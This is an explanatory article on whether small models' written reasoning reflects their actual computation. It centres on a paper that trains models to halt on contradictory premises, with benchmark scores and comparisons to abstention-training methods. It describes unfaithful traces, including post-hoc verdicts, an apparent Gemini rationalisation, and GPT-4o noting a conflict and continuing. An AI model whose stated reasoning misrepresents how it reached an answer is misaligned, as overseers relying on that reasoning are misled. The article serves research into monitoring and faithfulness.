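# Chain-of-thought faithfulness in small models trained to halt on contradictions

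## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful

Many language models write out reasoning before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace, and they call it faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be well written and logically flawless without being faithful, because the model may have reached its answer through computation that the trace doesn't reflect.

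In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained small models (1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters) to begin each reasoning trace with a written check of the premises and to stop deducing if the premises contradict each other. After training, the models gave the required answers on every contradictory problem in the held-out test set. This result does not show whether the written check causes the models to stop or whether something else in the network produces both.

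### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the model repeats the computation on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

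Between the input and the probabilities lie the hidden states. The model is a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

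The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term transforms what the position already holds. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities. A position cannot attend to later positions, so only the last position has access to the entire context, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

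A written token is therefore an input like any other. Once the model has written "the premises conflict", every later position can attend to those words, and the probabilities for the answer can depend on them. But the premises are still in the context too, and so are the hidden states that the model computed while reading them. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) splits the generation of a trace and an answer into two factors, which in simplified form are

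$$p(\text{trace}, \text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{trace} \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{trace})$$

The question appears in the last factor as well as the first. Nothing in the architecture forces the answer to go through the trace.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of eliciting reasoning traces with a prompt, by placing a few worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt would give only the answer, 11, but the paper's version first explains that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best result at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When the researchers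 asked a smaller Google model to give its reasoning after the answer, or to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. So on those problems, both the content of the text and its position before the answer mattered.

Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that fully describing the underlying computation remained an open question. They also found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than they did without them. The halting models are far smaller than 100 billion parameters and learned to produce their traces through training, not from examples in the prompt.

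### A contradiction about Anne

The running example is a problem from Bao, Fu and Witbrock. Its only fact is that Anne is green or blue. Its rules are that green people are cold, blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. (The original also has a rule that young people are cold, which adds no new conclusions.) The query is whether Anne is nice.

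1. Anne is green or blue. If she is green she is cold, and if she is blue she is cold, so she is cold either way.
2. She is cold, so she is rough.
3. She is rough, so she is young.
4. She is young, so she is nice.

The answer is True. Now add a second fact: Anne is not cold or not nice.

5. Suppose she is not cold. That contradicts step 1.
6. Suppose she is not nice. That contradicts step 4.
7. The new fact allows only these two possibilities, so the premises cannot all be true.

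No two of the premises directly contradict each other. Finding the conflict requires following the whole chain from colour to niceness, so a model that is supposed to check its premises *before* deducing must either carry out the deduction somewhere to check them or find a shortcut. The benchmark creates its contradictory problems by adding a fact to a consistent one. If sentences of the form "not this or not that" appear mainly in those problems, the model may be able to recognise them from the sentence form alone.

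Classical logic has no rule requiring a reasoner to stop at step 7. Anne is nice, and she is either not cold or not nice, so she is not cold. She is also cold, by step 1. From "Anne is cold" it follows that Anne is cold or Anne is a teapot, since an "or" sentence needs only one true part. But Anne is not cold, so the other part must be true, and Anne is a teapot. The same argument works for any sentence. Logicians call this result explosion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

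Logics that block the argument are called paraconsistent. One practical reason to use them is that large databases often contain inconsistent records, because of typing errors and merged sources, and no general procedure finds every inconsistency. A system that still gives sensible answers from such records is more useful than one that shuts down.

Halting is thus a convention. Bao, Fu and Witbrock chose what they call a conservative semantics, under which, if the premises yield a contradiction, deduction stops and the benchmark labels every query False. They mention two alternatives, ranking the rules by priority and reasoning paraconsistently, but pursue neither. After a contradiction, the benchmark would label both "Anne is nice" and "Anne is not nice" False, so a False label on one does not mean that the other is true.

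### Faithful, plausible, valid, correct

The standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which covers language software in general and predates chain-of-thought prompting. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to assess it would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a software prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the software made that prediction may be worse than no explanation.

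The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. By extension, a trace is valid if each step follows from the premises and the steps before it. An answer is correct if it matches the benchmark's label, which is False for every query when the premises are contradictory. Invalid arguments can have true conclusions, so an invalid trace may still end in a correct answer.

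A reader who knows some logic and has the premises and the answer key can check validity and correctness from the written text, and can assess plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness also depends on what happened in the network. The invented traces below all use Anne's rules, and the third column gives the network's assumed behavior.

| Added fact | Trace | Actual computation | Plausible | Valid | Correct | Faithful |
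|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cold or not nice | Anne is cold, rough, young and so nice. But she is not cold or not nice. Conflict. Halt: False. | Reacts to the form "not … or not …" and derives nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not cold or not nice | The word "not" occurs twice, so the premises conflict. Halt: False. | Counts the occurrences of "not" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not cold or not nice | Anne is not cold or not nice, so she is not cold. But she is cold. Conflict. Halt: False. | Goes through these steps | Yes, at a quick reading | No | Yes | Yes |
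| Not green or not blue | Anne is green or blue, yet she is not green or not blue. Conflict. Halt: False. | Goes through these steps | Yes, at a quick reading | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, the step to "she is not cold" depends on first establishing that Anne is nice, which the trace never does. The two sentences in the last row do not conflict, because both are true if Anne is green and not blue, so the label for "Anne is nice" is True.

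A valid inference can also end in an incorrect answer. Given that A implies B, that A holds and that B does not, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often wrote that the premises were inconsistent and then concluded B anyway, so its answer did not follow the verdict in its own trace. Inferring B from A and "A implies B" is valid, and it is incorrect here only under the convention that the model should halt when it finds a contradiction. GPT-4o followed that convention on 56.0% of the 800 questions that Bao, Fu and Witbrock gave it.

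Plausible but unfaithful traces also occur outside invented tables. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned from the hemispheres and answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. When the places were swapped, it answered No in 126 of 200, and in the trace the researchers reproduce, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning across continents. Each trace is plausible on its own, and only comparing them suggests that the stated reasons did not determine the answer. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers concede that differently worded questions may elicit different facts.

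Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies. They asked for degrees of faithfulness, which could vary by model, task and region of the input space. For example, a halting model's verdicts might be faithful when two premises openly contradict each other but unfaithful when the contradiction takes four steps to find, as with Anne. There is no agreed way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

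### Three causal pictures

The written verdict comes before the answer but does not necessarily cause it, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. At least three causal structures would produce the same text.

In a causal chain, the premises lead the model to write the verdict, and the verdict leads it to halt. *CASE* (2026), a proposal for training more faithful models, defines faithfulness this way, allowing the instruction to influence the final answer only through the chain of thought. A verdict can meet this definition without showing much of the reasoning. The trace that Bao, Fu and Witbrock use for contradictory problems in one training stage states that there is a contradiction but doesn't name the premises involved. If a model writes such a verdict about Anne for the right reason, the steps from colour to niceness have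 taken place in its hidden states. The trace would then fall short of the standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which requires completeness (the trace discloses every critical cause) as well as causal relevance.

With a common cause, some feature of the premises produces the verdict and the answer separately. The feature might be superficial, such as the form of the added sentence. If it is instead the model's internal detection of the conflict, the definitions disagree about whether the verdict is faithful. The sentence "the premises conflict" would accurately state why the model halted, but deleting it would not change the answer. That verdict is unfaithful by the *CASE* definition but could count as faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's looser wording. Lanham and colleagues likewise hold that reasoning produced after the conclusion was fixed is not automatically unfaithful.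 An accurate verdict that has no effect on the answer may satisfy a user who wants only an explanation. But Bao, Fu and Witbrock describe the written check as a circuit breaker, which means it has to affect whether the model halts.

The remaining possibility is that the model settles on its answer first and then writes the verdict to fit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer pre-committed. A halting model might already lean towards False by the time it has read Anne's last premise, and then produce the kind of sentence that usually precedes False.

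An experimenter could test these pictures by taking the contradictory version of Anne's problem, overwriting the verdict with "the premises are consistent", and letting the model continue. Under a causal chain, the model should go on to deduce that Anne is nice and answer True. Under a common cause, it should still answer False because the premises have not changed. It should also answer False if it had committed to that answer before writing the verdict. To tell the last two cases apart, the experimenter would have to edit the hidden states to reverse the early leaning towards False. The verdict should then change too if the model wrote it to fit the answer, but not if it depends separately on the premises.

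This test can count desirable behaviour as unfaithful. A model that keeps answering False after someone has falsified its verdict has given the correct answer, which may be the better behaviour for safety. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* similarly notes that when a model overrides a mistake planted in its reasoning, it is being unfaithful, though this is perhaps what one would prefer.

Mixtures of reasoning and explaining are possible, and probably usual. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Guangsheng Bao et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, by corrupting its traces while leaving the questions alone. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, close to what a causal chain predicts. On the addition of long numbers it barely moved, from 78.2% to 76.4%. On ProofWriter, a set of rule puzzles much like Anne's, it fell from 52.0% to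 42.7%, and changes to the instruction alone also shifted the answers, so both the trace and the instruction seem to have influenced them. GPT-3.5 was not trained to halt, so for halting models these results are only a warning that the influence of the trace can vary by task within one model. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao et al., 2025) extends the analysis to newer reasoning models and concludes that a language model's real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. In a mixed halting model, overwriting the verdict would flip the answer on some problems and not others, or would lower the probability of False without bringing it to zero.

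### Three ways of training

Which picture fits a model depends partly on its training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make each token in a set of example texts more probable given the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same objective for pretraining on trillions of tokens, but fine-tuning uses a smaller and more selective set of texts. A halting model trained this way learns to reproduce a check followed by an answer, and it may learn to predict the answer from the check, the premises or both.

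Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In the pairs that Bao, Fu and Witbrock built for contradictory problems, the preferred trace contains a verdict that the premises are contradictory and then halts, while the rejected trace contains a verdict that they are consistent and continues. The verdict and the halt always change together, so no pair shows the model which should depend on the other.

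In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The main case uses an outcome reward of +1 if the trace's last line matches the output of a program that applies the rules, and −1 otherwise. A trace with a mistaken verdict and the right answer therefore receives the same reward as a trace that gets both right.

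## How a small model is trained to halt on contradictory premises

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao and colleagues try to correct logic inertia, their name for a model's tendency to continue a learned chain of deductions when the premises conflict. They suspected that this happens because models have no separate step for checking premises, so they trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to write one. The check exists only as text in the trace, and the architecture stays the same. The training stages are fine-tuning, preference training, a stage that teaches the model to treat logically equivalent rules alike, and finally reinforcement learning.

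### The benchmark

The benchmark has 100 groups of problems, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a fixed set of yes/no queries. A program generates every problem from one template by varying the entities and rules, so the test problems are new but similar in form to the training problems. The program then alters each base problem by deleting a redundant rule, deleting an essential one, adding a fact that contradicts the others, or rewriting rules in logically equivalent forms. For example, "people who are not rough are not cold" is equivalent to "cold people are rough". The hardest rewrites combine two to five such changes.

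Applied to Anne's problem, the changes give these labels:

| Version | Cold | Rough | Young | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base problem | True | True | True | True |
| Without "young people are cold" (redundant) | True | True | True | True |
| Without "young people are nice" (essential) | True | True | True | False |
| With "Anne is not cold or not nice" added | False | False | False | False |
| With rules rewritten equivalently | True | True | True | True |

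False has two meanings in this table. When the essential rule is missing, "Anne is nice" is False because nothing in the premises leads to it. When the premises are contradictory, it is False because the model should have stopped deducing. A model that tried to derive "Anne is nice" and failed would also answer False, so the answer alone can't show that a model has halted. Only the trace can distinguish the two cases, and only if it is faithful.

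Bao and colleagues write the convention as follows, with $\Gamma$ for the premises, $Q$ for the queries and $\bot$ for a contradiction:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \bot, \text{ then } \text{Label}(q) = \text{False for every } q \in Q$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "leads to". The researchers define it through a forward-chaining program to avoid explosion, which would make every query True. The program starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. It works on Horn rules, in which one or more conditions joined by "and" lead to a single conclusion. "Anne is green or blue" doesn't fit that format. A plain forward chainer can't derive from it that she is green or that she is blue, so it needs an extra step to conclude that she is cold, such as merging the two colour rules into "people who are green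 or blue are cold". One of the paper's variants of Anne's problem contains this merged rule.

The main scores use instance-level exact match, so a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every query correctly. On a contradictory problem, a model fails if it answers True to even one query. The researchers also average the scores over the base problems, the two kinds of deletion, the contradictions and the stacked rewrites.

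Models trained without the pipeline did very well on this benchmark until changes to the problems affected the answers. Qwen2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and BERT, an older Google model that classifies text rather than generating it, all scored 1.000 on the base problems and kept that score when a redundant rule was missing. Without an essential rule they scored between 0.250 and 0.295, and on contradictory problems they scored 0.000. Stacked rewrites badly hurt only Qwen2, which scored 0.645 on them and averaged 0.579 over the five conditions. BERT writes no reasoning, so its score of 0.000 on contradictions shows that logic inertia can arise without a chain of thought, from whatever a model has learned about the relation between premises and labels.

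### Fine-tuning on a written check

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 11,200 examples, which include base problems, altered problems and contradictory ones. Every example trace begins with "Step 1: Verify facts". The model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example trace, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities.

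During this training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else. When it predicts the answer, that text already includes the correct verdict, so the model never trains on an example in which the verdict and the premises disagree.

The training takes little compute. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and made three passes over the data. A single data-centre GPU is enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model, and a consumer card with 16 gigabytes of memory is enough for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

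Fusion-LRA, an intermediate model that had only this kind of fine-tuning, scored 0.988 on base problems but 0.705 on contradictory ones. In a February 2026 copy of the paper, Bao and colleagues explain that the model had learned the form of the check but sometimes reported that contradictory premises had passed. They call this shallow alignment. In these failures the verdict and the answer were both wrong, as one would expect if the verdict determined the answer. But a model whose hidden states did not represent the contradiction would also get both wrong, even if its answer never depended on the verdict.

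### Preferring the trace that halts

The next stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. A program builds about 11,200 pairs of traces from the benchmark. For contradictory problems, the traces follow fixed templates. The preferred trace halts after a statement that the premises are contradictory, while the rejected trace continues after a statement that they are consistent.

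The preferred template names no premises, so the same wording fits Anne's problem and every other contradictory problem in the benchmark. A model can therefore learn to produce it without ever writing that Anne must be both cold and nice and that one of her facts rules this out. Readers can see from the verdict that the model reported a contradiction, but they can't check whether it found the right one.

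With $y_w$ for the preferred trace and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable a trace has become since training began. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred trace by 10 and lowers that of the rejected trace by 10, the bracket becomes 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the paper, the loss falls to about 0.13.

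The formula treats each trace as a whole, but the log-probability of a trace is a sum of parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{verdict} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{rest} \mid x, \text{verdict})$$

Training can therefore make the rejected trace less probable in two ways. The model can become less likely to write "consistent" about contradictory premises, which makes its verdicts more accurate. Or it can become less likely to deduce *after* writing "consistent" when the premises are contradictory, which would teach it to disregard a false verdict and respond to the premises directly. Both changes lower the loss, and a score based on final answers can't show how much of each took place.

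Fine-tuning and DPO together brought the score on contradictory problems to 1.000. But the model was still sensitive to wording. When rules were rewritten using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "not the one or not the other", the score of a model trained with only these two stages could fall from 1.000 to 0.327. The researchers attribute this to surface-level pattern matching.

### Making equivalent rules interchangeable

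They addressed the problem with a penalty that they call Logical Invariance Regularisation, or LIRE. It takes a base problem $x$ and an equivalent rewrite $\tilde{x}$, feeds the model the same correct trace for both, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Writing $p_t$ for the probabilities under the original wording and $\tilde{p}_t$ for those under the rewrite, the loss is

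$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LIRE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde{p}_t) + \text{KL}(\tilde{p}_t \,\|\, p_t)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the original problem, $T$ is the length of the trace and $\lambda$ is 1. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only if they are identical. Its value depends on which set comes first, so the researchers average both directions. If the model gives True a probability of 0.8 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, and False is the only alternative, the two divergences are about 0.19 and 0.22 and the penalty at that token is about 0.21.

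The penalty did what they wanted on rewritten rules but damaged the model's handling of contradictions. These are the scores after each successive stage:

| After | Contradictory problems | Equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 1.000 | 0.741 |
| LIRE | 0.344 | 0.999 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen3-8B ended with the scores in the last row.

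Bao and colleagues explain the fall to 0.344 by saying that LIRE suppresses every change in the output when the premises change, including changes that should alter the answer. The formula compares only equivalent problems, so the insensitivity must have spread from those pairs to others. The cause may also be simpler. The ordinary fine-tuning term keeps training the model to deduce from the base problem $x$, so if contradictory problems were rare or absent at this stage, the model may just have become less used to halting. Continuing the fine-tuning without the penalty would distinguish these explanations.

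In either case, a model that had scored 1.000 on contradictions lost most of that ability during further training, even though that training included no instruction to ignore contradictions. The verification step was evidently not stored in a way that protected it from later training.

### Rewarding the parsed answer

The researchers call the final stage Reinforcement Learning from Verification Feedback, in which an external program does the verification. A parser looks for a last line of the form "Step N: Answer = ..." and extracts True or False from it. The outcome reward $r$ is +1 if this answer matches the forward-chaining program's label, and −1 if it doesn't or if the trace has no readable answer. The July 2026 copy of the paper also describes a trial in which Lean, a proof checker, takes over the program's role.

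The training algorithm is REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of reinforcement learning. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLVF}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r - b_t)\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\right], \qquad b_t = 0.99\,b_{t-1} + 0.01\,\bar{r}_t$$

where $\tau$ is the trace that the model wrote, $\bar{r}_t$ is the average reward in the current batch, and $b_t$ is a slowly moving average of past rewards. Subtracting $b_t$ means that the model learns from results that are better or worse than usual. If it has been answering 80% of problems correctly, the average reward is 0.6. A correct answer then makes its trace more probable with a weight of 0.4, and a wrong answer makes its trace less probable with a weight of 1.6.

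That weight applies to the whole trace, because $\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ sums the log-probabilities of all its tokens. A correct final False therefore reinforces the verdict that came before it, whether or not that verdict was correct. An outcome reward keeps the verdict accurate only to the extent that the model's answer already depends on it. When the answer does depend on it, incorrect verdicts tend to lead to wrong answers, so training makes them rarer, but an incorrect verdict doesn't lower the reward if the answer depends directly on the premises.

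The pressure also weakens as the share of correct answers approaches 100%, because $b_t$ approaches 1 and the weight on a correct trace approaches zero. If a model reaches a perfect score while still producing an occasional false verdict, further training does almost nothing to correct it.

Half of each training batch consists of base problems, and the other half mixes problems missing an essential rule, contradictory problems and equivalent rewrites. The same simple reward works for all of them because the program's answer stays the same for a rewrite and changes when a deletion or contradiction requires it. According to the researchers, this allowed the model to recover its sensitivity to contradictions without losing its new tolerance of different wordings.

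### Scores against other methods

The finished models had perfect scores on the held-out problems. The researchers compared them with several simpler training methods and with two models from other developers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-4B:

| Method | Base problems | Essential rule deleted | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 0.512 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| DPO alone | 0.475 | 0.267 | 0.510 |
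| Standard chain of thought | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.865 |
| Mixed-Aug (more varied data, no trace) | 0.525 | 0.405 | 0.972 |
| RA-CoT (standard chain of thought and DPO) | 0.263 | 0.593 | 0.690 |
| Fusion-LRA (fine-tuning on the written check) | 0.988 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| Full pipeline, 1.5B and 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.818 | 0.560 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.580 | 0.360 | 0.439 |

The Mixed-Aug result is the most interesting for faithfulness because the model wrote no reasoning and still gave the required answers on 97.2% of contradictory problems, far more than Fusion-LRA, which wrote out a check. So a small model can learn to answer False to contradictory premises without first writing that they conflict. Mixed-Aug's score of 0.525 on base problems suggests that it may have reached 97.2% partly by answering False too often. Bao and colleagues identify the same fault in RA-CoT,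 which answered False to nearly everything and got only 26.3% of base problems right. Only the full pipeline scored perfectly on both kinds of problem.

GPT-4o's 0.560 is a share of individual questions, drawn from 200 problems, whereas exact match is scored per problem. Its exact-match score for the same answers would be at most 0.560 and could be much lower, because a single True among a problem's four answers fails the whole problem. The researchers also ran Gemma-3-4B with the same prompts to check that the failure was not peculiar to one company's model, and it continued past the contradiction in 56.1% of cases. Both comparisons are between models that had not trained on this benchmark and models that had trained on thousands of examples of its conventions. They show that larger or more general models don't halt by default, but they are weaker evidence about whether the pipeline's models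 are better at noticing contradictions.

GPT-4o sometimes pointed out the conflict but continued the deduction anyway. Bao and colleagues write that their method prevents this by fusing the verification signal into the model's hidden states. But the four losses depend on token probabilities and the parsed answer, and none includes a term for hidden states. The training may still have had this effect, but confirming it would require measurements inside the network.

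The name Conflict-Aware Fusion also covers two training recipes. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the pipeline ended after fine-tuning and DPO. The July version added LIRE and the reinforcement learning. Both models scored 1.000 on contradictions. When an essential rule was missing, the February model scored 0.735, and the researchers called this the hardest remaining test. The July model scored 1.000 on it. The researchers also changed their explanation of why the method works. In February they credited DPO with raising the contradiction score from 0.705 to 1.000, but in July they stressed that a model trained with only fine-tuning and DPO could still fail on reworded rules.

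The February model never received a reward for its final answer alone, and every loss in its training included the text of the verdict. The July model went through a further stage in which a right answer earned full reward even if the verdict was wrong. Overwriting the verdict could therefore affect the two models differently, and comparing the results would help to show whether the outcome reward had weakened the connection between verdict and answer.

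### Two other ways to train a model to stop

Other researchers have trained models of similar size to withhold an answer, though for different reasons. Their methods differ from the last stage of Conflict-Aware Fusion in when the model should stop and in what the reward depends on:

| Method | The model should stop when | What it then answers | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-Aware Fusion (final stage) | The premises contradict each other | False | The parsed answer |
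| Reinforced Hesitation | It is too likely to be wrong | "I don't know" | The parsed answer and the format |
| ANCHOR | The premises don't settle the question | "Unknown" or "No" | The outcome, the length and a check of logical implication |

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether a prompt could get models to abstain. They gave eleven large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option of "I don't know". No model chose that option on any of the 1,273 medical questions, even when a wrong answer lost 100 points and a correct one earned a single point. But on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.91% without a penalty to 20.76% with the highest one.

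In one trace on a school mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, discussed the five-point penalty, called "I don't know" the safest answer and drafted that response. Its final answer was still a number, which the benchmark marked wrong.

Reinforced Hesitation changes the reward. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

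$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

which is above zero only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with $\lambda = 10$ it should be at least 91% sure. Responses that break the required format, or run past 4,096 tokens, cost half of $\lambda$.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in this way on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle has five to seven islanders, and the solver has to work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Eurydice claims that Victoria is both a knight and a knave. That is impossible, so Eurydice is a knave. Victoria claims that Eurydice is not a knave, which is false, so Victoria is a knave too. A contradiction in these puzzles is a clue about the speaker, so a solver that halted at one would not solve the puzzle.

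With $\lambda = 0$, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to distinguish puzzles they could solve from those they couldn't. With $\lambda = 10$, abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training and came back down to 10% by step 300. With $\lambda = 20$, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

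The prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it isn't confident, if the problem seems too complex or contradictory, or if it can't reach an answer within the token limit. This answer earns a reward of 0 whatever reason the trace gives, even if it gives none. Mohamadi and colleagues also assume that every question has a verifiable answer, so they treat an abstention as a sign of the model's limits, never as a correct finding about the premises. They contrast their method with Abstain-R1, which also rewards a correct statement of what is missing from the question.

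The separate answer "I don't know" still has an advantage over the convention in Conflict-Aware Fusion because, unlike False, it can't be confused with the result of a failed deduction.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole et al., 2025) comes closer to the problem of checking premises. It defines honesty in deduction as giving a conclusion only when the premises entail it and abstaining otherwise. In the GraphLA problems, sentences compare the prices of restaurant dishes, and the model has to work out one price. Removing a comparison breaks the chain leading to that price, so the correct answer becomes "Unknown". In the GraphLI problems, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. Roughly half of the problems are unanswerable because the researchers removed or altered a premise, or altered the conclusion.

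None of this teaches a model to recognise contradictory premises. The unanswerable problems in Liu and colleagues' data lack information rather than contradict themselves. Liu and colleagues discard chains of rules that contain a contradiction, and they check that an altered problem is not a tautological implication, meaning one that holds whatever the facts are. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion (the principle of explosion), which makes any implication with such premises tautological, so this check should remove any contradictions that the alterations introduce.

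Their training method builds on GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the responses are wrong and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This often happens when a small model faces a hard problem. Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a correct trace to each group as if the model had written it. If the model's own five responses all get a reward of 0 and the added trace gets 1, the added trace has an advantage of about 2.24 and each of the others about −0.45, so the model can learn from the question.

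They prove that the added trace contributes a term to the update that points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on that trace:

$$\frac{\hat{A}^\star}{G\,|y^\star|}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

Here $y^\star$ is the correct trace, $|y^\star|$ its length, $\hat{A}^\star$ its advantage and $G$ the number of traces in the group. The factor $\alpha_t$ drops to zero for tokens whose probability has already risen too far in the current update. So ANCHOR trains the content of the reasoning as well as rewarding the result. A search program writes the correct traces by exploring every branch of the problem and leaving the successful path until last. In the price problems, each step has to derive the price of one dish, and the final step uses those prices to determine whether the question has an answer. These traces are far more specific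 than the preferred template in Conflict-Aware Fusion, and a reader could check each step against the premises.

The reward is less specific than the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues describe GRPO as optimising only the final outcome. Their own reward combines a length term with "logic-implication verification", which they say encourages logically consistent steps. Neither the reward nor the added traces test whether the model's answer depends on the steps it writes.

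On the price problems, ordinary GRPO taught all three small models to answer "Unknown" every time, so they scored 1.000 on the unanswerable problems, 0.000 on the answerable ones and 0.500 overall. With ANCHOR, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.993 on both kinds, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.983 on the unanswerable problems but only 0.229 on the answerable ones. On the if-then problems, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 0.783 with GRPO to 0.860 with ANCHOR, and to 0.923 when it also trained on easier problems first.

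## What the halting scores leave undecided

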